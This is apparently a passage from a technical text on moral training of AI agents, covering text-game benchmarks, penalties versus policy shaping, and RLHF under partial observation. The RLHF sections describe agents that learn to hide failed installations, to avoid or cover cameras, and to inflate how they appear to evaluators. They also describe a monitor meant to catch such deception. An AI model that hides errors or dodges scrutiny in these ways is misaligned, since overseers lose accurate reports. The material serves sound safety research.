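To measure how immorally agents behave in Infocom's games, a group of graduate and undergraduate students learned the programming language the games were written in. They then spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code and marking the lines where something morally significant happens. Because the labels are in the code, the game reports each labelled event however the player causes it.

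Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. For harm to others, the degrees include these examples:

| Degree | Examples |
|---|---|
| 3 | Killing a person, torture |
| 2 | Injuring someone, theft, killing an animal |
| 1 | Trespassing, lying, eavesdropping, rude language |

A failed attempt counts one degree lower, to a minimum of 1. To check the labels, two annotators separately judged 42 scenes from three games. They always agreed on the broad category and agreed on the degree 95% of the time.

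The main measure, immorality, adds up the degrees of all harm to others in one run of a game, so three lies count as much as one murder. The same problem arose with Wang's agent, when ten broken vases outweighed a death. Hendrycks and colleagues note that researchers can weight harms differently, for example by counting murder 100 times as heavily as theft.

The labels also don't account for justifications. Annotators marked an action if it was bad in some respect according to at least one of several moral traditions, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, even if other considerations could outweigh that. Breaking into a house to rescue a child would still be marked as trespassing. The "perfect" labels in the experiments below match this scheme exactly, but an agent that avoided every labelled action would sometimes do the wrong thing.

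### Games that reward wrongdoing

The labels show that the games' own points match ordinary morality poorly. In one scene, the player earns points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way. In others, the player earns no points for helping an old man and loses none for blowing pepper in a butler's face. One game takes away the same number of points for torture as for ruffling leaves.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this reward bias. To measure it, they had experts write walkthroughs, which are lists of commands that reach the maximum score quickly. In these walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. The experts took few unnecessary immoral actions, so most of the immoral actions that earned points were probably hard to avoid in reaching a full score.

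The figure includes minor offences such as trespassing, and it counts rewarded actions rather than points. But it shows that a designer who trains an agent in an existing game may be rewarding wrongdoing without intending to. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that future agents trained on many games would pick up the games' biases, much as language models do from text.

### Two ways to discourage an action

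The baseline agent works in two stages. A language model, GPT-2, suggests commands that might make sense in the scene. A second network then estimates the value Q of each command, which is the reward the agent expects to earn from then on. The agent picks a command at random, with probabilities that favour higher values:

P(a) = e^Q(a) ÷ Σ e^Q(a′)

The sum runs over all the suggested commands. The two interventions enter this process at different points.

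When the agent takes an action that counts as immoral, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from its reward. The network gradually learns from such experiences to assign the action a lower value.

With policy shaping, the reward stays the same. Before the agent chooses, the program checks each suggested command and subtracts 10 from the estimated value of any that count as immoral:

Q′(a) = Q(a) − 10 if a counts as immoral, and Q(a) otherwise

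Suppose a guard is blocking a door and the agent is considering three commands. The table shows how likely the agent is to choose each one. The penalty column assumes the agent has already learned the full effect of the penalty.

| Command | Estimated value | No intervention | Penalty of 0.5 | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the guard | 3 | 67% | 55% | 0.01% |
| Talk to the guard | 2 | 24% | 33% | 73% |
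| Wait | 1 | 9% | 12% | 27% |

Both interventions require a way to identify immoral actions. One version used the game's own labels, and the other used RoBERTa, a language model that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on short everyday scenarios labelled with moral judgements. This model works much like the normative prior trained on *Goofus & Gallant*.

### What the agents did

Each agent trained for 15,000 steps in runs of up to 100 commands. So that agents would meet scenes from every part of a game, training took place from five starting points, with the walkthrough playing the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the steps. These are the averages over all 25 games:

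| Intervention | Source of moral labels | Immorality per run | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | Classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | Perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping | Classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping | Perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

With either source of labels, policy shaping reduced immorality more than the penalty did. None of the interventions lowered the agent's score much.

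The paper's text reports that policy shaping with the classifier reduced immorality by 64%, but the fall from 3.13 for the baseline to 1.90 for the shaped agent is only 39%. The reported figure probably comes from dividing the difference by the shaped agent's figure instead of the baseline's, which gives about 65%.

Two games also account for about half of the improvement. Immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in Starcross, although neither agent made any progress there, and from 9.31 to 2.70 in Moonmist. Over the other 23 games, the average reduction was about a quarter, and in three of them the shaped agent behaved worse than the baseline.

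### Why the penalty did worse with perfect labels

With perfect labels, the penalty left almost ten times as much immorality as policy shaping. Both methods used the same labels, so classifier errors can't have caused the difference.

Part of the explanation is that the penalty is small. As the guard example shows, a penalty of 0.5 changes the agent's probabilities only slightly, even after the agent has learned it completely. If two commands are otherwise equally attractive, the agent still picks the penalized one 38% of the time. The experiment therefore compares adjustments of different sizes as well as different methods, since the policy shaping adjustment is 20 times as large as the penalty. A penalty of 10 might have come much closer to policy shaping. It might also have taught the agent to do nothing useful, as penalties for misplaced blocks apparently did to the building assistant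 in Minecraft.

The penalty was also small compared with the rewards for wrongdoing. An immoral action that earned 5 points was still worth 4.5 after the penalty. The penalty was the same for every immoral action, so murder and eavesdropping reduced the agent's reward by the same amount, even though the labels distinguished between them. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same fault in the game that punished torture and ruffling leaves equally.

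The other reason is that an agent has to learn a penalty from experience. It must commit the offence, lose reward and revise its estimate, then apply what it learned to new scenes with different wording. With thousands of objects and 15,000 steps of training, the agent will encounter many immoral actions only once or not at all. Policy shaping, by contrast, works from the first command. The agent with the classifier took immoral actions at a lower rate than the baseline throughout training, which matters if training happens where real people could get hurt.

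Penalties have an advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues call fundamental, which is that they come after the action and so can depend on what it caused. Suppose opening a valve floods a room full of people. Someone who reads only the command "open the valve" has no reason to object, but a penalty for the flood would teach the agent not to open the valve next time. Penalties can also steer an agent away from situations in which every option is bad, as they may have done for Pac-Man, whereas this kind of policy shaping is based only on the next command. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

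### What the classifier got wrong

Policy shaping removed 96% of the immorality with perfect labels and 39% with the classifier, so the classifier's mistakes mattered more than the choice of method. The classifier rated an immoral command from the games as worse than another command 72.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. On a difficult set of written moral questions, it was right 63.4% of the time.

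One reason is that the classifier had even less information than the agent, which itself observed only part of the game. The program put "I" in front of the agent's command and gave the classifier only the resulting sentence, such as "I take the purse." Without a description of the scene, the classifier could not determine whose purse it was.

Hendrycks and colleagues set the classifier's threshold so that it would flag 10% of the harmless commands in a test set drawn from the walkthroughs. If 20 of 1,000 commands were immoral, the classifier would flag 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so most of its flags would be mistaken even if it caught all 20 immoral commands. The threshold also depended on the games' own labels, so the classifier's results were not wholly independent of them.

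The results were worse without a threshold, when the program subtracted 10 times the classifier's score from each command's value. A harmless command with a score of 0.2 lost 2 points of estimated value, which made the agent about seven times less likely to choose it relative to a command with a score of zero. Immorality rose to 2.42, and the share of points earned fell to 3.08%.

Replacing the classifier with one that estimates how pleasant a situation is raised total immorality to 2.44 but reduced the most serious offences from 0.054 to 0.040 per run. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a 34% reduction, but it is about 26%. Dividing the change by the smaller number would again explain the difference. Which classifier is better therefore depends on whether the designer cares more about the number of offences or about the worst ones.

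### Agents that hardly play the game

All of these agents earned less than 4% of the available points, so we can learn little from the results about competent players. An untrained agent with random network weights, which chose from the same kind of suggestions, had an immorality of 2.75 and earned 0.88% of the points. Training for points raised the immorality only to 3.13. Most of the harm therefore came from typing plausible commands rather than from trying to score. Preventing it barely lowered the agents' scores because it had earned them almost no points.

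An expert averaged 14.12 in immorality per run and finished with a full score. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the agent with policy shaping and perfect labels caused less harm than the expert per percentage point of progress. But the expert had to get past every obstacle in the game, including those that may require an immoral action, and the agent never reached most of those obstacles.

Policy shaping might also work differently on a more competent agent. Subtracting 10 from a command's estimated value effectively bans the command as long as the estimated values of the other commands are close to it. Suppose a competent agent knows that stealing a key leads to another 30 points and that every other command leads to 5. Stealing is still worth 20 after the subtraction, so the agent steals the key. In that case a large enough reward can outweigh the adjustment, just as it can outweigh a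 penalty.

Similar agents still struggled with these games years later. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) used the games to study how an agent's personality affects its choices. In 10 of the 25 games, agents of every personality ended more than 90% of their attempts without scoring.

### Language models in the same games

Large language models have made much more progress. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, had them play the same 25 games for up to 500 commands each, with the full history of the game as input. The models could return to any earlier point, as human players do by saving the game. In one version, they also received Infocom's official hint booklets. The researchers measured progress by puzzles and milestones instead of points, and they measured harm with the 2021 labels. These results are for some of the models:

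| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 7.4 | 7.0 |

We can't compare these figures with those from 2021 because the runs were longer and progress was measured differently. Within the table, though, Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress, but Grok 4 did much more harm. Much of the harm was therefore unnecessary for progress, even among capable players.

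Longer runs support the same conclusion. When Phan and colleagues allowed 800 commands instead of 500, Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress without hints rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%, but its harm rose from 15.9 to 39.8. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen a milder version of this pattern in their agents, which earned most of their points early in a run but kept causing harm at a steady rate. Agents may try any available action once they are stuck.

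The models were told to finish the game, and their instructions did not mention ethics, so these results describe their default behavior. They don't test penalties or policy shaping.

They do show a difficulty with partial observability that more information does not solve. The models had the full history of the game's text, but in Zork I some models misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. In Wishbringer, most could not get back down a cliff, although they only had to reverse the directions they had taken up it. An agent with a perfect record can still form a false belief about its situation. To follow a norm that depends on past events, such as one about who owns an object, it must get such details right.

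### MACHIAVELLI

Many agents struggle to type valid commands. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this problem by using stories in which the player chooses from a list. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) compares these stories to "Choose-Your-Own-Adventure" books and notes that the same choice in the same scene always leads to the same next scene. The benchmark has 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes in total, and 30 of the games are for testing.

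The benchmark has three groups of measures:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Ethical violations | Scenes in which the player breaks a moral rule, such as a rule against killing, stealing, spying or deception |
| Disutility | Scenes in which the player's actions make other characters worse off |
| Power | The player's physical, economic and social influence, and influence on others' well-being |

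The results depend on these definitions. Deception includes white lies and lying by omission. Disutility counts the scenes that leave others worse off, not how much worse off they are, so an insult and a massacre can count the same. Power can include gains that aren't wrong, such as economic influence earned through honest work. Each measure is a total for the whole playthrough, so an agent whose story ends early has fewer opportunities to do harm.

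*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* recreated several of Pan's agents and ran them on ten of the test games. One was trained by reinforcement learning to maximize points. Another was trained the same way but with an "artificial conscience", which extends Jiminy Cricket's policy shaping to disutility and power. A third was a language model, Llama 2 7B, instructed to behave morally. In the results below, points are a percentage of the points available, and the other columns are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

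| Agent | Points | Violations | Disutility | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 177 | 164 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 with moral instructions | 12.4 | 97 | 101 | 99 |

In MACHIAVELLI, unlike in Jiminy Cricket, training for points clearly made agents behave worse. The trained agent earned about 2.5 times as many points as random play and committed 62% more violations. The trade-off was mild, however, because the artificial conscience removed most of the extra harm and lowered the agent's score by only 7%. Results also varied widely between games. For killing, the agent trained for points had a mean of 162 and a standard deviation of 190, which suggests that it killed very often in some games and seldom in others.

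Llama 2 scored barely higher than random play, so its behaviour is weak evidence of whether moral instructions would restrain a capable model. Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4 instead.

### Shaping an agent after training

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* also tried to improve the agent without retraining it, which takes several hours for each game. At every choice, the method mixes two sets of probabilities. One comes from the trained agent, and the other comes from a classifier that favours actions without a particular fault, such as deception:

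π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

With α at 0, the trained agent decides alone, and with α at 1, the classifier does.

| Share given to the classifier | Points | Violations | Disutility | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 162 | 177 | 164 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 118 | 103 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 102 | 96 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 96 | 88 |

The paper presents shaping the agent after training as better than the artificial conscience, and violations are slightly lower when the classifier has at least half the weight. But at the same level of violations, 106, the agent trained with a conscience scored 27.7 and the agent shaped afterwards scored 19.2. When the classifier had all the weight, the agent scored no higher than random play.

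The formula helps explain the loss. The classifier's scores don't reflect how to win, so giving them a fifth of the weight means that about one choice in five is made without regard to the aims of the game. The mixture also limits how much wrongdoing the method can prevent. If the trained agent is certain to kill someone, then with α at 0.5 the mixed policy will still do so at least half the time, whatever the classifier's output. Subtracting a penalty from the estimated value, as in Jiminy Cricket, imposes no such minimum.

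Timing probably matters as well. The agent with a conscience learned to play while the conscience was active and could look for other ways to score. The agent shaped after training had already learned a strategy that relied on violations, like the Pac-Man agent whose supervisor was added only after training. Shaping an agent later is more flexible, since a user can change which violations it avoids without retraining it.

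### Swapping one wrong for another

Each of these shaped agents avoided a different kind of fault. When the classifier for killing had full control, killing fell from 162 to 50. But total violations, averaged over the agents, were still 95.

Some violations, such as killing and physical harm, fell together. But deception and spying tended to rise when killing and other harm fell, probably because many scenes offer the player a choice between a violent solution and a dishonest one. A penalty for killing can therefore produce an agent that lies, which is an improvement only if the designer considers lying less serious. Even an agent with access to the true labels could not avoid every violation, because in some scenes all the choices are wrong.

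The classifiers caught about 90% of the faults on average, but because faults are rare, most of their errors were false alarms. Judging by the published scores, only about one in nine of the actions flagged for killing involved a killing, and only about one in 75 of those flagged for unfairness were unfair. The researchers accepted this because a false alarm in a game only makes the agent more cautious. That caution lowers the agent's score, and in a hospital or a rescue, an agent that avoids harmless actions could do harm.

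The same method works in reverse. When the researchers set it to favour wrongdoing, with α at 0.8, agents trained with an artificial conscience went from 102 to 163 on killing and from 98 to 162 on deception. Both new figures are at or above those of the agent trained only for points. The researchers present this as useful where the original training encouraged or discouraged the wrong things. It also means that good behaviour learned in training gives little protection against someone who controls how the agent makes its final choices.

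More recent work achieved a better trade-off in at least one game. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a method for limiting an agent's actions cut violations in Pendragon Rising from 30.0% to 8.2% while the agent kept 76% of its reward.

Researchers now also use both sets of games to compare finished language models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that averages scores from MACHIAVELLI, the TextQuests harm measure and four other tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score at the time, 33.6. The other tests include virology questions and resistance to jailbreaks, so the average doesn't show how a model behaved in the games.

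## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

In the text games, the moral labels were part of the game's code, so a penalty could depend on facts the agent couldn't see. Outside a game, the person or program that assigns the reward often sees only part of what happened, and the penalty can depend only on that part.

In a variant of the earlier example, the robot can still take a shortcut through a room where someone may be asleep, but it incurs the penalty P only if its camera has recorded the sleeper. The camera records the room if the robot looks through the door, but records nothing if the robot walks straight into the dark room.

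| Plan | Penalty for waking someone | Penalty only if the camera recorded the sleeper |
|---|---|---|
| Go round | 0 | 0 |
| Enter blind | 4 − 0.3P | 4 |
| Look, enter only if empty | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Look, enter either way | 3.5 − 0.3P | 3.5 − 0.3P |

With the new penalty, the robot's best plan is always to enter without looking, and it wakes someone 30% of the time. The size of P makes no difference, because the robot never does what P penalises.

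The new penalty also gives the robot a reason to avoid information. Suppose the camera recorded every room automatically, with no deduction from the robot's reward for recording. With P above 4, the robot would stay out whenever it saw a sleeper and would earn 0.7 × 4, or 2.8. If it covered the camera, it would earn 4, so it would give up as much as 1.2 in reward to cover it. In Cake or Death, such information could not lower the agent's expected reward. That result assumes that observing something doesn't change the rewards, but here observing creates the record that triggers the penalty.

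The designer could add a penalty for entering without looking, and any penalty above 1.7 would work. But "look before you enter" is a different norm, which the robot would break even by entering an empty room without looking.

If there is no recording, the evaluator can instead estimate the probability q that the robot woke someone and deduct qP. The robot then looks first if qP is above 1.7. With P = 10, the robot looks first if the evaluator correctly sets q at 0.3, but enters without looking if the evaluator sets it at 0.1.

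### Learning from an evaluator's impressions

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies how an evaluator's beliefs affect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method companies use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A program infers a reward function from their choices, and the agent learns to maximise it.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators who judged it from a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball.

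In the model that Lang and colleagues use, the agent sees the full state. The evaluator sees only O(s), the observations that a run s produces, and forms a belief about which run produced them. If G(s) is the true return of a run, the evaluator values it at

G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Here B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to run s′ after seeing those observations. When comparing two runs, the evaluator usually chooses the one with the higher G_obs, and is more likely to do so when the difference in G_obs is larger, as in MORAL's formula for comparisons. Lang and colleagues consider this model optimistic because real people also make other mistakes.

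Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. The agent then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over its runs, instead of J, the average of G, which the designer wanted it to maximise. In a reply under a forum post about the paper, also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang agrees that the problem would remain even if the program already knew how the evaluator scores every observation.

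J_obs and J are equal when the evaluator knows the agent's policy and how the world works, and updates with Bayes' rule, because the errors then cancel on average. For example, an evaluator who knows that the robot always enters blind can deduct 0.3P for every unrecorded entry. This evaluator could give correct feedback without observing anything. But people usually don't know the policy in such detail when they give feedback, and the policy changes during training.

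### Looking good at the expense of doing well

When J_obs and J differ, the learned policy can go wrong in two ways. To define them, Lang and colleagues measure how far the evaluator overestimates or underestimates each run. E⁺(π) is the average overestimate under policy π, counting zero for runs that the evaluator doesn't overestimate, and E⁻(π) is the average underestimate. They compare the learned policy with the policy that is truly best:

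- **Deceptive inflation:** the learned policy increases the overestimate and looks better to the evaluator.
- **Overjustification:** the learned policy reduces the underestimate but earns less true reward.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it makes the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor reporting on last week's work. Fifteen minutes would be enough for the report, and using the whole hour leaves no time to plan the next steps.

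Their main theorem says that if standard RLHF learns a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy shows at least one of these failures. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that the truly best policy, π*, does not also maximise J_obs. The proof starts from the fact that the evaluator cannot both overestimate and underestimate the same run. The average overestimate minus the average underestimate is therefore the total error:

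E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The learned policy π looks better than π* but is worse, so

[J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π)] > 0

Substituting the first equation for each policy and rearranging gives

[E⁺(π) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. The policy shows deceptive inflation if the first is positive and overjustification if the second is.

The robot with the camera shows deceptive inflation if the evaluator assumes that no recording means no sleeper. With P = 10, entering blind appears to be worth 4 but is actually worth 1, while the evaluator correctly values looking first at 2.3. The robot doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because the definition depends only on the evaluator's errors and the resulting scores.

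The theorem doesn't establish how often RLHF learns a suboptimal policy. A misleading appearance also doesn't always mean that the policy is bad. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent's action looks better than it is but is still the best one available.

### Hiding a failed installation

One of the paper's worked examples includes an explicit penalty for concealing failure. An agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for general computing. The evaluator sees only a log. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with error messages suppressed.

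The agent receives a reward of 1 for installing the driver and 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails, and a further r if it hides the failure. If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator believes with probability h that the agent hid a failure and with probability 1 − h that it stopped after installing the driver. The table uses r = 1.

| Chance of success and suspicion h | Return | Stop | Install, log errors | Install, hide errors |
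|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 0.5 | True | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 50% and 0.5 | As the evaluator sees it | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% and 0.9 | True | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| 10% and 0.9 | As the evaluator sees it | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

When installation succeeds half the time, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors, but it learns to hide them. A visible failure gives a total of 1 − 5, or −4. A hidden failure looks to the evaluator like 1 − h(5 + r), which is 1 − 0.5 × 6, or −2. In general, the agent hides errors if

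h < 5 ÷ (5 + r)

To prevent this, the evaluator's suspicion must exceed 0.83 when r is 1, but only 0.1 when r is 45. A designer can therefore compensate for a trusting evaluator with a larger penalty. But if the evaluator has no suspicion (h = 0), no penalty is large enough, as with the robot that is penalised only for sleepers on camera.

A suspicious evaluator causes a different problem when installation succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after the driver, but the evaluator would take stopping as a sign of a hidden failure. So the agent attempts the installation anyway, with full logging, and the evaluator usually sees it fail. The agent gives up 3.5 in true reward to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification.

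Stopping is actually best whenever the chance of success is below one third. But standard RLHF never selects stopping if success is possible, whatever the values of h and r. This is because, when the agent installs CUDA with errors suppressed, a failure looks exactly like stopping to the evaluator, while a success looks much better.

Lang and colleagues tested the example by learning rewards from a simulated evaluator. With a 50% chance of success, the agent switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the formula predicted. This confirms the calculation, but the experiment didn't measure how suspicious real evaluators are.

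A later experiment with a language model offers indirect support. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of a model different beliefs about whether its grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. Early in reinforcement learning, the model broke an explicit promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other. Later in training the gap was much wider, and the rate was 9% when the model believed the grader rewarded honesty. The experiment varied what the grader was said to reward, not what it could see, but it suggests that training can make honesty depend more on the grader.

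### When several rewards fit the same feedback

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it assumes that the evaluator sees everything. If the learning program is instead given what the evaluator saw and believed, it can search for a reward function that explains the evaluator's choices, but there may be several.

Suppose an evaluator sees that the robot used the shortcut but has no recording, and believes there is a 0.3 chance that it woke someone. With P = 10, waking someone is worth −6 in total and passing through an empty room is worth 4, so the evaluator values the run at 0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × 4, or 1. An evaluator who valued waking someone at 8 and passing through an empty room at −2 would also value the run at 1. The program therefore can't determine from unrecorded runs alone whether the evaluator wants the robot to let people sleep or to wake them.

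Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Feedback determines the returns only up to a constant and a set of possible changes they call the ambiguity. A change belongs to this set if a reward on states could produce it and if, for each possible observation, it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief. These changes can alter which policy is optimal, whereas potential-based shaping, which feedback may also fail to reveal, leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

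In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback reveals only the average reward for the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, rewards of 110 for success with errors suppressed and −90 for success with normal logging fit the feedback as well as the true rewards of 10 and 10. An agent trained on the wrong rewards would suppress errors.

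Sometimes other runs resolve the ambiguity. In a second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A quiet success with NumPy looks the same as stopping after Python. But the evaluator can identify other runs, and these determine the value of stopping. That leaves only the value of a quiet success unknown, and the program can calculate it from the feedback on the ambiguous log.

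The researchers compared standard RLHF with a version that was given the simulated evaluator's beliefs. In four settings, two for each example, standard RLHF never found the optimal policy. The other version found it in three and failed in the fourth, where the feedback was ambiguous. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback was ambiguous there too. They also show that some reward functions that fit the feedback can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would, so a program given the evaluator's beliefs still needs a way to choose among the reward functions that fit.

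### Modelling what the evaluator believes

This remedy requires knowing the evaluator's belief for every observation, and beliefs differ from person to person. It also treats a belief as a probability distribution over complete sequences of states, but nobody forms such a distribution when reading a log with thousands of lines. Lang and Forré therefore model beliefs about features, such as whether the robot woke someone, and assume that the evaluator's valuation is a weighted sum of these features.

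Suppose the evaluator gives weight g to taking the shortcut and w to waking someone, and ignore the cost of looking. The program receives feedback on two kinds of run, with going round worth zero:

| What the evaluator sees | Believed chance that someone woke | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot enters after recording a sleeper | 1 | g + w = −6 |
| The robot enters with no recording | 0.3 | g + 0.3w = 1 |

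Together the equations give the true values, g = 4 and w = −10. The second equation alone would not determine them. The recorded case helps because the program assumes that waking someone matters equally whether or not the camera recorded it.

Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The feedback determines the return of every run if each feature combination that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believes occurred, where weights can be negative. The evaluator has to judge a sufficiently varied set of observations, but doesn't have to see every run.

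The program must also be right about the evaluator's beliefs. If it assumes 0.3 for an unrecorded entry when the evaluator believes 0.25, it infers g = 4.7 and w = −10.7, which are close to the true values. If the evaluator believes 0.6, the program infers that g is about −0.3, and the robot never takes the shortcut. Lang and colleagues had proved that sufficiently small errors about beliefs produce only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity.

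Nobody has a full list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré show that a model doesn't need the evaluator's exact features if it can represent every valuation and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. For example, a model with separate features for waking adults and waking children can represent an evaluator who cares only about waking people. But it also has more weights to determine, and the feedback might not be enough to determine them if the evaluator never judged a case involving a child. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models, but they call this proposal preliminary and haven't tested it.

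### Letting the evaluator see more

In some situations, no way of giving or interpreting feedback is enough. Lang and colleagues describe an abstract case that resembles a cleaning task, in which a robot can do nothing, clean a room, or hide the mess. Cleaning is best, but it occasionally fails and leaves the room as messy as doing nothing would. A room with hidden mess looks exactly like a clean one.

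No reward based only on the room's appearance makes cleaning the only optimal policy. If the evaluator rewards rooms that look clean, the robot hides the mess, because hiding always works. If the evaluator rewards rooms that look messy, the robot does nothing. If the evaluator is indifferent, the robot has no reason to prefer cleaning. The evaluator therefore needs information beyond how the room looks.

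Lang and colleagues mention two ways to give evaluators more information. The designer could combine many cheap judgements based on partial observations with a few expensive ones based on full observations. Evaluators could also question the agent about what happened, but nobody has found a reliable way to get an AI system to report everything relevant it knows.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a monitor that reads the agent's full run, including the steps that the original evaluator doesn't see. The monitor either describes a deception or reports that there was none, and a separate verifier checks its claim. The verifier's score V is c if the monitor correctly exposes a deception, 0 if it correctly finds none, and −c if it is wrong. The monitor learns to maximise V, while the agent learns to maximise

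R_obs − λV

Here R_obs is the original evaluator's reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the monitor reports correctly and the agent doesn't deceive, provided that the verifier is perfect, at least one of the truly best policies is honest, and λ is large enough. λ must make the expected penalty for each deceptive policy exceed the extra advantage it gains from the evaluator's errors.

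For the robot that enters blind, with P = 10, that advantage is 3. If the monitor could see every sleeper, the expected penalty would be 0.3λc, so the condition would require λc to exceed 10, the original penalty for waking someone. This is stricter than necessary, since a penalty above about 5.7 was enough to make the robot look first.

The verifier can make mistakes as long as its average score for any claim is off by less than c/2. A correct claim then still scores higher on average than a wrong one, so the monitor has a reason to be accurate. The designer must also make the penalty large enough to deter deception despite those mistakes.

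Li and colleagues tested the method on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in role-playing, search and online shopping tasks. They report that it reduced deception by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative in role-playing, and raised success without deception by 15.3% in search and 39.8% in shopping. The advantage persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. They train the monitor along with the agent because penalising what a fixed monitor flags can make misconduct harder to detect without ending it.

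This kind of monitor helps if there is a record that the evaluator didn't read. In the CUDA example, a monitor could see from the agent's commands that the agent had suppressed the error messages. But the robot that walks into a dark room leaves no record of the sleeper. A monitor reading the robot's log could establish only that the robot entered without looking.

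## Language models trained with moral rewards

A language-model agent acts by writing text, so it usually leaves a fuller record than a robot in a dark room. As in the text games, it also observes its surroundings through text, such as the output of a command or software tool. Much of the state stays hidden, including what the user really wants, the contents of files the agent hasn't opened and what other agents are doing. The reward can come from a rule (such as whether a program passes its tests), another model that scores the output, or a person.

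When the reward comes from people comparing outputs, nobody has to write down the values the model should learn. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, see this as a weakness. They instead wrote moral rewards as explicit formulas and used them to train a small language model to play a game.

### The game and its rewards

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the agent's points first and the opponent's second.

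| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns the agent one more point in that round whatever the opponent does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated version, the players meet again and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

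| Reward | What the agent receives each round |
|---|---|
| Game | Its own points |
| Deontological | −3 if it defects against an opponent who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Game plus deontological | Its own points, minus 3 for the same breach |

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating raises the total from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the opponent defects. Under the combined reward, the penalty outweighs the one-point gain from defecting only if the opponent cooperated last time. An agent that looks one round ahead should therefore copy the opponent's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat.

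The rewards also differ in what must be observed to compute them. Tennant and colleagues point out that the utilitarian reward requires both players' points or a reliable estimate of them, whereas the deontological penalty requires only the opponent's last move. If the agent is unsure of that move, the combined reward gives the familiar threshold. An agent that believes with probability b that the opponent cooperated expects a penalty of 3b for defecting, so it defects if b is below one third. With the deontological reward alone, defecting gains nothing, so even a small chance that the opponent cooperated deters the agent from defecting.

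The norm has a gap, though, because an agent can end its obligation by breaking it, much as Alcaraz's tram made itself late so that it could speed. Suppose both players have been cooperating and the opponent plays tit-for-tat. An agent that starts defecting and never stops incurs the penalty twice, for a total of 6. After that, the norm no longer applies because the opponent is defecting too. With these payoffs, the agent would gain nothing by doing this, because it would earn 1 point a round instead of 3.

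### Training the model

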